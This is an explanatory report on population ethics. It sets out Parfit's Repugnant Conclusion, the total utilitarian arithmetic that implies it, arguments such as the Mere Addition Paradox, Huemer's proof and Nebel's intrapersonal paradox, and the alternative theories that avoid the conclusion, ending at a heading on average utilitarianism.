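# The Repugnant Conclusion and Total Utilitarianism

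## What the Repugnant Conclusion says

The Repugnant Conclusion is a claim in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be. Roughly, the claim is that however happy the people in one world are, a world with far more people would be better, even if all of those people had lives barely worth living. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named the claim and made it famous in 1984. The conclusion follows from total utilitarianism (also called aggregate utilitarianism, the total view or totalism), the view that the better of two outcomes is the one with the larger sum of welfare. Many philosophers think the conclusion is plainly false and count it against the theory, while others accept it.

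In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a couple who cannot decide whether to have another child. They would love the child, who would have a life well worth living. Nobody else would be worse off, and the couple's own reasons for and against are evenly balanced. People disagree about whether the good life the child would have gives the couple a moral reason to have the child. Some think it does, because an extra life worth living makes the world better. They must then decide how much extra lives count when a larger population would lower everyone's quality of life, and total utilitarianism is one answer.

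### Parfit's definition

Parfit compares two imaginary populations. Population A has at least ten billion people, all with "a very high quality of life". Population Z is "some much larger imaginable population" in which everyone has a life "barely worth living". The Repugnant Conclusion is that, whatever A is like, there must be some Z that would be better, "if other things are equal". Parfit draws each population as a block whose width shows the number of people and whose height shows their quality of life. A is a tall column and Z is a very long, very low strip.

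Parfit's definition begins with the words "any possible population", which make the claim a strong one. Its defenders must hold that, however good the lives in A are, some Z is large enough to be better. On the total view, if the lives in A become ten times as good, Z has to become ten times as large to compensate, so no single Z is better than every possible A. The minimum of ten billion people in A makes no difference to total utilitarianism, which gives the same result when A has one member. The definition also leaves open what a population is. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* mentions several readings: all lives past, present and future, only the present and future ones, the next generation, or just the lives that some action affects.

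Z only has to be "imaginable". Nobody will ever have to choose between A and Z, because the world's resources could not support so many people, and some conclude that moral theories can ignore the comparison. Parfit replies that Z is merely technically impossible, like other cases that would take more resources than there are. A deeply impossible case would take a major change in the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature, and people may have no idea what they are judging when they consider one.

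In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) compares Z with Robert Nozick's Utility Monster, an imaginary being who gains more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Nozick used the Monster against utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to it. Parfit answers that for the Monster's gain to exceed the misery of billions, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. He argues that nobody can imagine such a life even dimly, so Nozick's case is a poor test of the theory. He regards Z as a second Utility Monster, whose huge sum of happiness comes from the number of lives rather than the quality of one life. People can imagine this Monster by picturing one life that is barely worth living and then supposing that there are very many of them.

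The phrase "if other things are equal" sets aside any further respect in which Z might be worse, such as injustice. Parfit explains in a note that the lower quality of life still makes Z worse in one way. The Repugnant Conclusion is that this bad feature matters less than the good feature of having enough extra people whose lives are worth living. So someone who accepts the conclusion can agree that it is a great pity that nobody in Z lives well.

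By "better" Parfit means better as an outcome. He distinguishes this from the most common use of "morally better", which applies to people and acts. For example, it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not happened, even though it was nobody's wrongdoing. A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes in this sense when the number and identity of the people in them can differ (axiology is the theory of value). Total utilitarianism is a population axiology, and does not by itself imply that anyone ought to do anything. Getting from "Z is better than A" to "one ought to bring about Z" requires another premise, such as the classical utilitarian rule that one ought always to produce the best outcome available. Someone who believes in individual rights, or who thinks morality permits people to put their own projects first, can hold that Z is better and deny that anyone has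 a duty to create it.

The conclusion is a problem for non-utilitarians too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out that most people recognise some obligation to make the world better, at least when they can do so with modest sacrifice and without violating anyone's rights. They therefore also need a view about which outcomes are better. They cannot settle the comparison between A and Z by appealing to rights or promises, because we can suppose that none bear on it.

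Last comes "barely worth living". A person's welfare level is how good that person's life is, taken as a whole, for the person who lives it. The neutral level is welfare zero, where a life is neither good nor bad for that person. Lives below it are bad for the people who live them. In one of Parfit's examples, torturers keep their victims alive in such agony that all of the victims would kill themselves if they could. A life barely worth living falls on the other side of the line, only just. Parfit notes that a life could end up there in two ways. It could contain ecstasies that narrowly make up for its agonies, or it could be painless and drab. He asks his readers to imagine Z as drab. Nobody in it ever suffers, but the only good things anyone has are "muzak and potatoes", muzak being the bland recorded music that plays in shops and lifts. (How such a life compares with the lives that most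 people actually lead is a matter of dispute, and it affects how far the intuition against Z deserves trust.)

### The sum

Total utilitarianism assigns each life a number for its welfare level and adds the numbers. If a population has n members with welfare levels u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, its value is

V = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ = Σ uᵢ

which equals the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. Lives above the neutral level raise V, lives below it lower V, and a life at exactly zero leaves V where it was.

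Suppose that A contains ten billion people, each at level 100. Its value is 10¹⁰ × 100 = 10¹². Suppose that everyone in Z is at level 0.1. Each of these lives adds a thousandth of what a life in A adds, so it takes a thousand of them to match one. With 10¹³ people, or ten trillion, Z has exactly the same value as A, and with any more than that it is better. In general, Z is better than A whenever

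number in Z > number in A × (welfare in A ÷ welfare in Z).

If welfare in Z is above zero, however slightly, the right-hand side is finite, so some population size exceeds it. This is enough to derive the Repugnant Conclusion from total utilitarianism.

| Population | People | Welfare of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| B | 20 billion | 60 | 1.2 trillion |
| Z, at the break-even size | 10 trillion | 0.1 | 1 trillion |
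| Z, at twice that size | 20 trillion | 0.1 | 2 trillion |

Before discussing Z, Parfit considers a less extreme case, population B in the table. B has twice as many people as A, all of them worse off but still more than half as well off. Unlike Z, B could be a real alternative for a country deciding on its rate of growth. The larger population might have worse housing, overcrowded schools, more pollution and somewhat lower incomes. The total view ranks B above A, just as two bottles more than half full hold more than one full bottle. Parfit compares Z to a vast heap of bottles with a single drop of milk in each, which may hold the most milk of all. Many people already think that B is worse than A, but Z is a more serious test of the total view because quality of life falls much further.

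The Repugnant Conclusion follows whether or not welfare consists only of pleasure. Parfit gives one version of the total principle for hedonists, who hold that only happiness makes a life go well, and another that adds up "whatever makes life worth living", which may include friendship, knowledge or achievement as well as happiness.

The sum requires that welfare can be measured and added on one scale. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick explicitly assumed this in *Methods of Ethics*. He held that every pleasure and pain has a certain quantity, positive, negative or perhaps zero, that each can be at least roughly weighed against any other, and that equal amounts of pleasure and pain cancel out. Without common units, he wrote, trying to make the sum as great as possible would be "a mathematical absurdity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the assumption to the Archimedean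 property of the real numbers, which is that for any positive x and y, however small x and however large y, some whole number n makes nx greater than y. If welfare has that property, enough small amounts of it add up to more than any large amount.

The choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking, because doubling every welfare level doubles every sum. Moving the zero point, however, can change the ranking when populations differ in size. If two outcomes each contain n people, adding a constant c to everyone's score adds nc to both sums and leaves their order unchanged. With different numbers of people, the sums change by different amounts. Suppose the neutral level in the example was set a little too low, and every score should drop by 0.2. People in A are still at 99.8, but people in Z go from 0.1 to −0.1. Z's total is now a huge negative number, and each additional person lowers it further.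 Total utilitarians therefore need to know where lives stop being worth living in order to compare populations of different sizes.

Imprecision is less of a problem. Parfit believed that lives are only roughly comparable, and used exact heights in his diagrams for convenience. If nobody can tell whether the lives in Z are at 0.1 or 0.01, making Z ten times as large ensures that the total view still ranks it above A. To avoid the conclusion by appealing to imprecision, a critic would have to make the stronger claim that no number of lives like those in Z could outweigh the lives in A.

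### From Sidgwick to Parfit

The arithmetic behind the Repugnant Conclusion is much older than the name and appears in Sidgwick's book, first published in 1874. Sidgwick assumed that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain, and inferred that if average happiness stays the same, utilitarians should want as many people as possible. He then considered a harder case, which he said utilitarians had largely overlooked, in which the population grows but average happiness falls. Here he weighed the happiness that the extra people enjoy against the happiness that the rest lose. The best population size is then the one at which the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest, not the one at which the average is greatest, as economists of the school of Malthus often assumed. This means the population should grow until an additional person's happiness only just makes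 up for what everyone else loses by the addition.

Sidgwick admitted that common sense would find "a certain air of absurdity" in this. He meant the false exactness of applying a precise formula to quantities that people can only guess at. He did not discuss a vast population with lives hardly worth living. Nor does his rule lead there when resources are limited, even if a given resource does more good to those who have less. Parfit explained why spreading resources as thinly as possible over as many people as possible would not produce the greatest sum. A good part of what each person consumes only brings that person's life up to the point where it begins to be worth living, and adds nothing to the sum. Suppose each person needs s units of resources to reach this neutral level, and has a welfare equal to the square root of anything beyond s. A fixed stock then yields the greatest sum when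 each person gets 2s. A utilitarian planner with limited resources therefore need not aim at anything like Z, so the word "imaginable" is necessary in the statement of the Repugnant Conclusion.

Edgeworth soon put the question in mathematical form. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), he sought the distribution of means and labour, and the quality and number of the population, that would give the greatest possible happiness. The Cambridge metaphysician J. M. E. McTaggart came closer to the later debate. In *The Individualism of Value* (1908), he argued that the goodness of the universe is not a unity but a "mere aggregate" of separate values, which can be added together by quantity. In the second volume of *The Nature of Existence*, published posthumously in 1927, he accepted a conclusion that he drew from this idea, but remarked that it would be repugnant to certain moralists. He wrote this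 more than half a century before *Reasons and Persons* appeared.

Parfit worked on these questions through the 1970s, in papers such as *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), and he reached the Repugnant Conclusion while trying to solve a different problem. *Reasons and Persons* asks what is wrong with a policy of depletion, under which a community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves a much lower quality of life for many centuries afterwards. A policy on that scale changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two nobody alive would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. Because these later people have lives worth living, depletion is worse for none of them, which rules out the obvious explanation that it harms them. Yet the policy still seems bad, and the Non-Identity Problem is Parfit's name for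 the need to explain why.

Parfit's own view was that the identity of the people makes no difference. He imagined two medical programmes, with money for only one. One would treat women during pregnancy and cure the children they were carrying. The other would advise women to wait two months before conceiving, so that they had different, healthy children. Each would mean that 1,000 more children a year started life without a certain handicap. Only cancelling the first programme would leave particular children with a handicap that the programme would have cured. Parfit still judged the two equally worthwhile, and inferred that a low quality of life can be bad without being worse for anyone.

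Parfit could state a principle for cases where the same number of people will live either way: it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. That principle gives no verdict when the numbers differ, so he wanted a wider one that would. He called it Theory X because he did not yet know what it was. The total view is an obvious candidate. It agrees with his principle whenever the numbers are equal, since the same number of people with less welfare each have a smaller total, and it also covers every other case. But it ranks Z above A. Parfit therefore required more of Theory X. According to Arrhenius (2013), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, the theory had to solve the Non-Identity Problem and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without having other unacceptable implications. Parfit did not find such a theory, though he ended the book still hoping that someone would.

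### The argument against total utilitarianism

As an objection to the theory, the Repugnant Conclusion has a simple form:

1. Total utilitarianism implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
2. The Repugnant Conclusion is false.
3. So total utilitarianism is false.

The argument is valid, so if its two premises are true, the theory is false. Given a single scale of welfare, the implication in the first premise follows by multiplication, and defenders of the total view do not usually contest it. Nor can they defend the view by replying that Z will never exist. Parfit illustrates this with negative utilitarianism, the theory that only the relief or prevention of suffering matters. On that theory, the painless destruction of all life on Earth would be the best outcome, since there would be no more suffering. Replying that nobody can bring this about would not defend the theory, because a negative utilitarian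 would still have to regret the inability. Someone who firmly believes that the end of all life would be very bad should therefore reject negative utilitarianism.

If the argument against total utilitarianism works, it also defeats a broader view. Parfit observes that to keep believing that Z is worse than A, one must also give up the view that a large enough gain in the total quantity of what makes life worth living can outweigh any loss in its quality. Many people who would not call themselves utilitarians may hold that view.

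Parfit supports the second premise, that the conclusion is false, with a judgement about a case rather than a proof. In 1984 he wrote that he found the conclusion "hard to accept", and in 1986 that most people do, and that most people believe Z would be much worse than A. The judgement is strong and widely shared, but good enough reasons to believe total utilitarianism would also be reasons to think it mistaken. Other arguments, including one that Parfit called the Mere Addition Paradox, lead to the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming total utilitarianism. The rest of this report considers whether the second premise is true.

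## Arguments that reach it without assuming utilitarianism

The arguments that reach the Repugnant Conclusion without total utilitarianism start from narrower claims, such as that it is not bad for extra people to exist if their lives are worth living and they hurt nobody, and that things improve when the worse off gain more than the better off lose. People who care about equality, or about the worst off, can accept these premises without adding up welfare. If they still think Z is worse than A, they have to say which premise is false.

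### The mere addition paradox

Parfit's argument is the best known. According to Nebel (2019), in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, a draft was circulating as early as 1973, and Peter Singer discussed it in print in 1976, six years before Parfit published it. The argument relies on what Parfit calls mere addition, in which one of two outcomes contains extra people whose lives are worth living, who affect nobody else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. He imagines the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In one version the Americas are empty, and in the other the people living there are worse off than the people across the ocean. Neither group knows that the other exists, so neither can have treated the other unfairly.

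Suppose population A has 100 people at welfare level 100. A+ has 100 people at level 100 and another 100 at level 40. B has 200 people at level 75.

| Outcome | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 at 100, and 100 at 40 | 14,000 | 70 |
| B | 200 at 75 | 15,000 | 75 |

Many people are inclined to believe three things about these outcomes:

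1. B is worse than A.
2. A+ is not worse than A.
3. B is better than A+.

The three beliefs contradict each other. If A+ is worse than B and B is worse than A, then A+ must be worse than A, which the second belief denies. This step relies on transitivity, the rule that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Parfit named the contradiction the Mere Addition Paradox. Each belief is already an overall judgement that takes into account conflicting values, such as equality and the sum of benefits, so the contradiction is more than an ordinary clash of values, and at least one of the beliefs must be rejected.

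The case for the second belief is that A+ contains everything good in A, plus 100 more lives worth living. Average utilitarians reject this belief because average welfare falls from 100 to 70. So do those who think an added life improves things only if its welfare exceeds some level above 40. Others object to the inequality in A+. Parfit agrees that this inequality is a bad feature, but he denies that every way of removing it would be an improvement. He thinks it would be better if the extra people were as well off as everyone else, but not if they had never lived.

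The third belief concerns outcomes with the same number of people. If A+ changed into B, the better-off group would fall from 100 to 75 and the worse-off group would rise from 40 to 75, so the worse-off would gain more than the better-off lost. The total and the average would both rise, and the inequality would disappear. Parfit supposes that the change happens slowly, through natural changes in the environment, so that nobody takes anything from anybody. Anyone who denies that this is a change for the better has to give the fortunes of the best-off group more weight than those of the worst-off. Parfit calls this the Elitist View and points out that it would apply to the actual world too. On one version, a far greater gain to malnourished children in Africa might not outweigh some loss to Europeans with very good lives.

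The remaining belief is that B is worse than A. Parfit (1996) wrote that the other two beliefs are harder to deny, and that people therefore seem forced to give this one up. Critics have tried several ways of keeping it.

One reply is that A+ must be worse than A, because A+ is worse than B and B is worse than A. Parfit answers that anyone could reject any one of three inconsistent beliefs by citing the other two. To escape the paradox this way, a critic must compare only A and A+ and honestly believe that it was bad in itself that the extra people ever lived.

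Another reply is that the argument contains a trick. The extra people are supposed to harm nobody, yet in B the original group has lost a quarter of its welfare. Parfit avoids this by moving the example into the past. He supposes that A+ was the actual state of the world in the ninth century, and that it never changed into B. The extra people then take nothing from the others. If their existence did not make the world worse, and a change to B would have improved it, then B would still not have been worse than A.

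Some critics say that A+ is worse than A only when A+ could have changed into B. This is somewhat plausible as a claim about what someone ought to do, because whether an act is right can depend on the other options. Parfit thinks it is implausible as a claim about how good the two outcomes are, because whether A+ was worse than A cannot depend on whether a third outcome, which never came about, was possible.

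Repeating the same steps leads from B to Z. The next round adds 200 people at level 30 to B, keeping the proportions of the first addition, and then brings everyone to level 56.25. Each round doubles the population and lowers the shared welfare level by a quarter.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 75 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 56.25 | 22,500 |
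| 4 | 1,600 | 31.6 | 50,625 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 10.0 | about 256,000 |
| 16 | about 6.6 million | 1.0 | about 6.6 million |

After 16 rounds, about 6.6 million people live at about level 1, and further rounds would bring that level arbitrarily close to zero. Anyone who thinks that mere addition makes an outcome better and rejects the Elitist View must accept that every round is an improvement. By transitivity, the last population is then better than the first, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

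However, this follows only if A+ is better than A. The paradox assumed only that A+ is not worse than A, and Parfit showed that this weaker belief does not lead all the way to Z. He compares the choice to judging a literary prize between a novelist and two poets. The judges may think that neither the novelist nor the first poet is worse than the other, because novels and poems are only roughly comparable, and that the second poet is slightly better than the first. It does not follow that the second poet is better than the novelist, so "not worse than" is not transitive in such cases. A critic who accepts that B is not worse than A, and that the next population, C, is not worse than B, can still say that C is worse than A. At this stage the critic has had to give up the original judgement about B but not the one about Z.

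### When everyone already there gains too

Parfit closed this gap with a stronger version, in which the extra lives come with a benefit to everyone else. He illustrates it with possible futures for humanity, each with ten billion people alive at any time. In one, history lasts two thousand more years. The quality of life is extremely high throughout, though lower in the second thousand years than in the first, and then the Sun grows much hotter and everyone dies. In a longer future, everyone who lives during those two thousand years is better off than anybody in the shorter one. Near the end of that period, people dig deep caves, and their descendants live underground for many thousands of years. Life in the caves is worth living but far less good than on the surface.

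If the longer future is worse, it would be better for the cave people never to exist, even if everyone who does live would then have a lower quality of life. Parfit calls this belief absurd. Suppose next that the surface people give up a little so that the people of the next two thousand years can gain far more, and both groups end up at the same level. That looks like a further improvement. The same kind of change can then include later and later generations, until everyone in history lives at close to the level of the caves. Each step is an improvement, so by transitivity the final future is better than the short one in which everyone had a superb life.

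Parfit places the cave lives slightly above what he calls the Bad Level. He takes the idea from Gregory Kavka, who had suggested that some lives are so deprived that it is bad if anyone lives them, even though they are worth living. This rules out by definition the objection that the cave lives are bad in themselves. As a result, the series ends a little higher than Z, with lives that are "crimped and mean" rather than barely worth living. Parfit still found this very repugnant.

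Michael Huemer, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, offers a proof that takes only two comparisons. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, starts from three principles about worlds:

- The Benign Addition Principle: if x is what would result from raising the well-being of everybody in y and also adding new people with worthwhile lives, x is better than y.
- Non-anti-egalitarianism: if x and y contain the same people, and x has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of well-being, x is better than y.
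- Transitivity, as defined above.

In each principle, "better" means better with respect to utility. Huemer assumes that the worlds do not differ in other ways, such as justice, freedom or knowledge.

| World | People and welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | the 100 million people in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

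A+ is better than A by the Benign Addition Principle, because the original million each gain a point and all the newcomers have lives worth living. Z is better than A+ by Non-anti-egalitarianism, because the same people exist in both and Z has the higher total, the higher average and perfect equality. By transitivity, Z is better than A.

This version is harder to resist than Parfit's original for two reasons. The addition makes A+ better than A, rather than merely not worse, so critics can't avoid the conclusion by calling the two worlds roughly comparable. The argument also applies to people who see nothing good in creating happy people. On their view, mere addition gives A+ nothing that A lacks, but benign addition makes everyone who exists in both worlds better off in A+. Huemer argues that A+ is therefore better whether or not we count the newcomers' interests. He supports this with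 what he calls the Modal Pareto Principle, which holds that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. The original million prefer level 101 to level 100, and the newcomers would rather live at level 1 than not at all.

One can still deny the Benign Addition Principle, but only by holding that the extra lives do enough harm to cancel a benefit to every existing person, not just that they add no value. Average utilitarians hold something close to this, because the average in Huemer's example drops from 100 to 2. Critical-level theorists, who think lives below some positive level make the world worse, can also reject the principle, as can those who think each additional life counts for less than the one before. Other critics attack the second comparison. Parfit came to think that losing one of the best things in life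 could make a change bad even if the change brought great net benefits, so he could deny that Z is better than A+. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny transitivity. Jan Narveson's view that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone also violates transitivity. On his view, both of Huemer's comparisons hold, but A is better than Z because everyone in A would be worse off in Z.

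Huemer defends transitivity with the well-known money pump argument. Imagine someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she has A, she will pay a small fee to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She then has A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

His proof establishes more than the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose Z had 100 million people at only 1.01, for a total of 101 million, just above A's. We could then choose an A+ in which the original million are at 100.001 and the newcomers at 0.005. A+ is still better than A, and because its total is only about 100.5 million, Z is still better than A+. Huemer takes this to suggest that we should accept total utilitarianism's ranking of worlds in general. If he is right, principles about benefiting everyone and not opposing equality lead to total utilitarianism, even for someone who meant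 to avoid it.

Most of the ideas in this argument are older than Huemer's paper. Nebel mentions a similar version by Thomas Schwartz from 1979. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng used Non-anti-egalitarianism in a closely related argument in 1989, and Huemer credits him with naming the principle. Parfit in 1986 and Torbjörn Tännsjö in 2002 also described cases in which adding people benefits those who already exist.

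### The spectrum argument

The spectrum argument uses a series of populations, each far larger than the last but with slightly lower welfare per person. Everyone within a given population has the same welfare, so unlike the two previous arguments, this one does not use A+, a world in which some people are much worse off than others. No step requires a view about equality or about adding badly-off people to a world of well-off ones.

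The premise is that a slight drop in everyone's quality of life can be worth it if there are enough additional people. Many people who reject total utilitarianism would accept that a population of a hundred billion at welfare level 95 is better than one of ten billion at level 100, because the quality of life differs so little. The next comparison is between the hundred billion and a trillion people at about 90, and each later step also lowers welfare by 5 percent and multiplies the population by ten. After 90 steps, welfare has fallen to just under 1, and there are 10¹⁰⁰ people. If every step is an improvement, then by transitivity this last population is better than the ten billion at level 100.

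The tenfold increase is far more than the total view requires, since population growth of about 5.3 percent is enough to keep the total unchanged after a 5 percent drop in welfare. Someone who thinks that quality matters much more than quantity can require a thousandfold or a millionfold increase at each step, and the argument still goes through with a larger Z. The argument requires that some increase in population be large enough to make up for each drop in welfare, even if a utilitarian would accept a different one.

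The size of the drops matters more. If each drop is a fixed proportion of what remains, the series falls below any positive level after finitely many steps. A critic might instead accept a drop of 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. These drops add up to less than 10 points, so the series would never fall below 90 or get near Z. But then the critic has to say that below some high level, no number of extra people makes up for a further small loss, which is hard to believe when the loss is too small for anyone to care much about.

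Anyone who wants to stop the argument while keeping transitivity must therefore find two neighbouring populations, almost equally well off, where the higher one is better however many people the lower one contains. Parfit made a similar move with music, suggesting that no amount of lesser music could make up for the loss of Mozart's, even if Haydn's remained. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, as Parfit admitted, and that other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn. A small difference in quality does not seem able to support an unlimited difference in value.

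Temkin and Rachels instead conclude that "better than" is not transitive, because they accept two judgements that conflict with transitivity. As Huemer describes their view, a slightly weaker pleasure that lasts much longer is better than a stronger one at every point from ecstasy down to the mildest pleasure, but no length of mild pleasure is as good as, for example, fifty years of ecstasy. So the spectrum argument supports the Repugnant Conclusion only for someone who is more confident that "better than" is transitive than that Z is worse than A.

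### Nebel's intrapersonal argument

Jacob Nebel's argument starts from the good of a single possible person. A couple is about to conceive a child from a particular sperm and egg, which could produce only one person, Sally. If they go ahead as planned, Sally will certainly have a mediocre life, barely worth living. They could instead add a substance that will either give her a wonderful life or prevent conception. Nebel asks which option is better for Sally's sake.

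Nebel calls such options prospects. A prospect assigns an outcome to each state the world might be in, and the couple can have some idea of how likely each state is. The probability of the lucky state is p. The numbers in the table are only illustrations, since his argument does not require welfare to be measurable.

| Prospect | Lucky state (probability p) | Unlucky state (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
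| A | 100 | Sally never exists |
| A+ | 110 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | 2 |

If p is high, A is clearly better for Sally than Z, but Nebel argues that Z is better when p is low enough. His argument has two steps that resemble the mere addition paradox. A+ gives Sally a better life than A in the lucky state and a life worth living in the unlucky one, so it seems better for her. The general claim behind this is the Probable Addition Principle, on which a prospect is better for someone if it improves her life in every state where she would have existed anyway and gives her a life worth living in all the other states.

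The second step compares A+ with Z. When p is tiny, A+ almost certainly leaves Sally at level 1 instead of level 2. Nebel asks us to suppose that a life at level 1 contains a fair amount of discomfort. Choosing A+ for a one-in-a-googolplex chance of a wonderful life would then be reckless. Nebel's principle of Minimal Prudence is that for any wonderful life, there is some chance of it so small that a guaranteed mediocre life is better than a gamble that offers that chance and otherwise gives a worse mediocre life. So Z is better for Sally than A+, and therefore better than A.

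This result is much easier to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion. Many people would not find it outrageous that a certain modest life is better for Sally than a minute chance of a wonderful one and near-certain non-existence. But Nebel shows how to get from it to the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose, to keep the example small, that a one-in-three chance of a wonderful life is already worse for a person than a certain mediocre one. Compare an outcome in which Ann alone exists, with a wonderful life, and an outcome in which Bob, Cat and Dan all exist, with mediocre lives. Four further principles connect them:

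1. If two outcomes contain the same number of people, all equally well off, they are equally good. So it makes no difference whether the one wonderful life is Ann's, Bob's, Cat's or Dan's.
2. Prospects that are bound to produce equally good outcomes are equally good, provided that they involve no inequality. So the certainty of Ann's life is as good as a fair lottery in which exactly one of Bob, Cat and Dan gets to exist with a wonderful life.
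3. If a prospect is better for each person who might exist, it is better overall, again provided that there is no inequality in anyone's chances or in the results. Nebel calls this Weak Pareto for Equal Risk. Bob, Cat and Dan would each do better with a certain mediocre life than with a one-in-three chance in the lottery, so the certainty of three mediocre lives is better than the lottery.
4. When two prospects involve no uncertainty, the better prospect is the one with the better outcome.

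Together they imply that the three mediocre lives are better than Ann's wonderful one. Realistic probabilities require more mediocre lives. If the chance has to be as low as one in a million, there must be at least a million mediocre lives for each wonderful one, so the argument implies that ten billion wonderful lives are worse than 10¹⁶ mediocre ones.

None of these steps involves directly ranking populations of different sizes or weighing one person's gains against another's losses, so some familiar replies are unavailable. Someone who holds Parfit's view about the best things in life can resist Huemer's argument by denying that Z is better than A+. But in Sally's case, the same view implies that she should accept an almost certain prospect of a life of discomfort for an arbitrarily small chance of the best things, which Nebel regards as absurd.

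Nebel is unwilling to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. He calls his argument a paradox rather than a proof, and thinks the Probable Addition Principle is its weakest premise. The principle fits badly with the common view that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, makes the conflict precise. Suppose a coin toss decides what happens to someone. Under one prospect, she has a fairly good life on heads and never exists on tails. Under another, she has a very good life on heads and a fairly good one on tails. Probable Addition implies that the second prospect is better for her. Swapping its two results, so that heads brings the fairly good life and tails the very good one, seems to make no difference. But then the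 prospects differ only on tails. If we may ignore heads, where the results are now the same, a very good life is better for her than never existing.

Nebel doubts the argument that non-existence cannot be worse for anyone. Suppose a coin is tossed, and one option gives Sally a wonderful life on heads and no life on tails, while another gives her no life on heads and a terrible life on tails. The first option is plainly better for her. Yet she would exist under only one of the options whichever way the coin lands, so the argument would rule out the comparison.

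Critics could instead judge a prospect by how well off Sally can expect to be if she exists, and ignore the states in which she does not. The economist John Harsanyi proposed this rule in letters to Ng in 1977. On this rule A is better for her than A+, since A guarantees a wonderful life to Sally if there is a Sally at all. But the rule goes badly wrong with miserable lives. It prefers certain existence at an average of −99.2 to a 10 percent chance of existing at −100 and a 90 percent chance of never existing. Limiting it to lives worth living avoids this result but leaves another problem. Nebel describes two prospects for two possible people, with four equally likely states:

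| Prospect | States 1 and 2 | States 3 and 4 | Expected welfare if one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | one person exists, at 19 | one person exists, at 1 | 10 |
| Second | one person exists, at 20 | both exist, at 2 | 8 |

The two people have the same chances, and Harsanyi's rule favours the first prospect for each. Yet in every state, whoever exists under the first prospect would be better off under the second.

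Francis shows that the argument can work without Probable Addition by replacing it with a principle that is much harder to reject: a prospect that guarantees a good life if the person exists is better for her than one that guarantees a bad life if she exists. With slightly stronger versions of Nebel's other premises, this principle also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. The main option left for critics is to deny Weak Pareto for Equal Risk and hold that a prospect can be better for everyone who might exist without being better overall.

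In reply to Nebel, Petra Kosonen gives one reason for denying it in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021). Some theories of choice treat very small probabilities as zero. On such a theory, each of the 10¹⁶ people in a lottery for ten billion wonderful lives should ignore a one-in-a-million chance of winning and prefer the certain mediocre life. But the lottery as a whole is certain to produce ten billion wonderful lives, so what is better for each person can differ from what is better overall. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, replies that combining this discounting with the view that enough great lives outrank any number of mediocre ones creates its own problems. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, also finds that money pumps can exploit people who discount small probabilities, and concludes that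 this makes discounting less plausible.

Weak Pareto has a surprising consequence even without transitivity. Francis's example works with 1,000 equally likely states and 999 groups of ten billion possible people. Under the first prospect, a different group exists with excellent lives in each of the first 999 states, and all the groups exist with mediocre lives in the last state. Under the second prospect, a different group exists with slightly better mediocre lives in each of the first 999 states, and all the groups exist with excellent lives in the last state. Both prospects give each person a one in a thousand chance of an excellent life and a one in a thousand chance of a mediocre one. Since the mediocre life is slightly better under the second prospect, that prospect is better for everyone, and Weak Pareto ranks it higher. But it carries a 99.9 percent probability that everyone who exists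 will have a mediocre life, while the first prospect carries the same probability that everyone who exists will have an excellent one.

Francis leans towards keeping Weak Pareto and accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, partly because rejecting Weak Pareto would still leave Parfit's and Huemer's arguments unanswered. Nebel suspects that the feeling of repugnance arises from this principle. People may care about love, creative work and sophisticated pleasures as things worth having in the world, and not mainly because they are good for those who enjoy them. They might then agree that a guaranteed mediocre life is better for each possible person and still refuse to give up a world that contains these goods. This makes Nebel uncomfortable, because it means caring more about the things in people's lives than about the people. Critics often accuse utilitarians of treating people as mere containers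 of value, but if Nebel is right, the accusation applies to those who reject the Repugnant Conclusion.

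## Average, diminishing-value and critical-level theories

Someone who is sure that Z is worse than A needs a population axiology that implies this. The simplest way to get one is to adjust the formula for total utilitarianism, which multiplies the number of people, n, by their average welfare. Average utilitarianism leaves out n. Diminishing-value theories, also called variable-value theories, replace n with a function f(n) that grows ever more slowly and never passes a fixed limit. Critical-level utilitarianism keeps n but subtracts a critical level, c, from the average.

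| Theory | Value of a population | A: 10 billion people at 100 | Z: any number of people at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | n × average | 1 trillion | grows without limit |
| Average | average | 100 | 0.1 |
| Diminishing-value | f(n) × average | about 632 billion | always below 1 billion |
| Critical-level | n × (average − c) | 900 billion | negative, and lower the more people there are |

The diminishing-value figures assume that the limit of f(n) is 10 billion, and the critical-level figures assume that c is 10. All three alternatives rank A above Z no matter how many people Z contains. Their problems appear when we use them to judge smaller changes, such as adding a few people to an existing population.

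### Average utilitarianism

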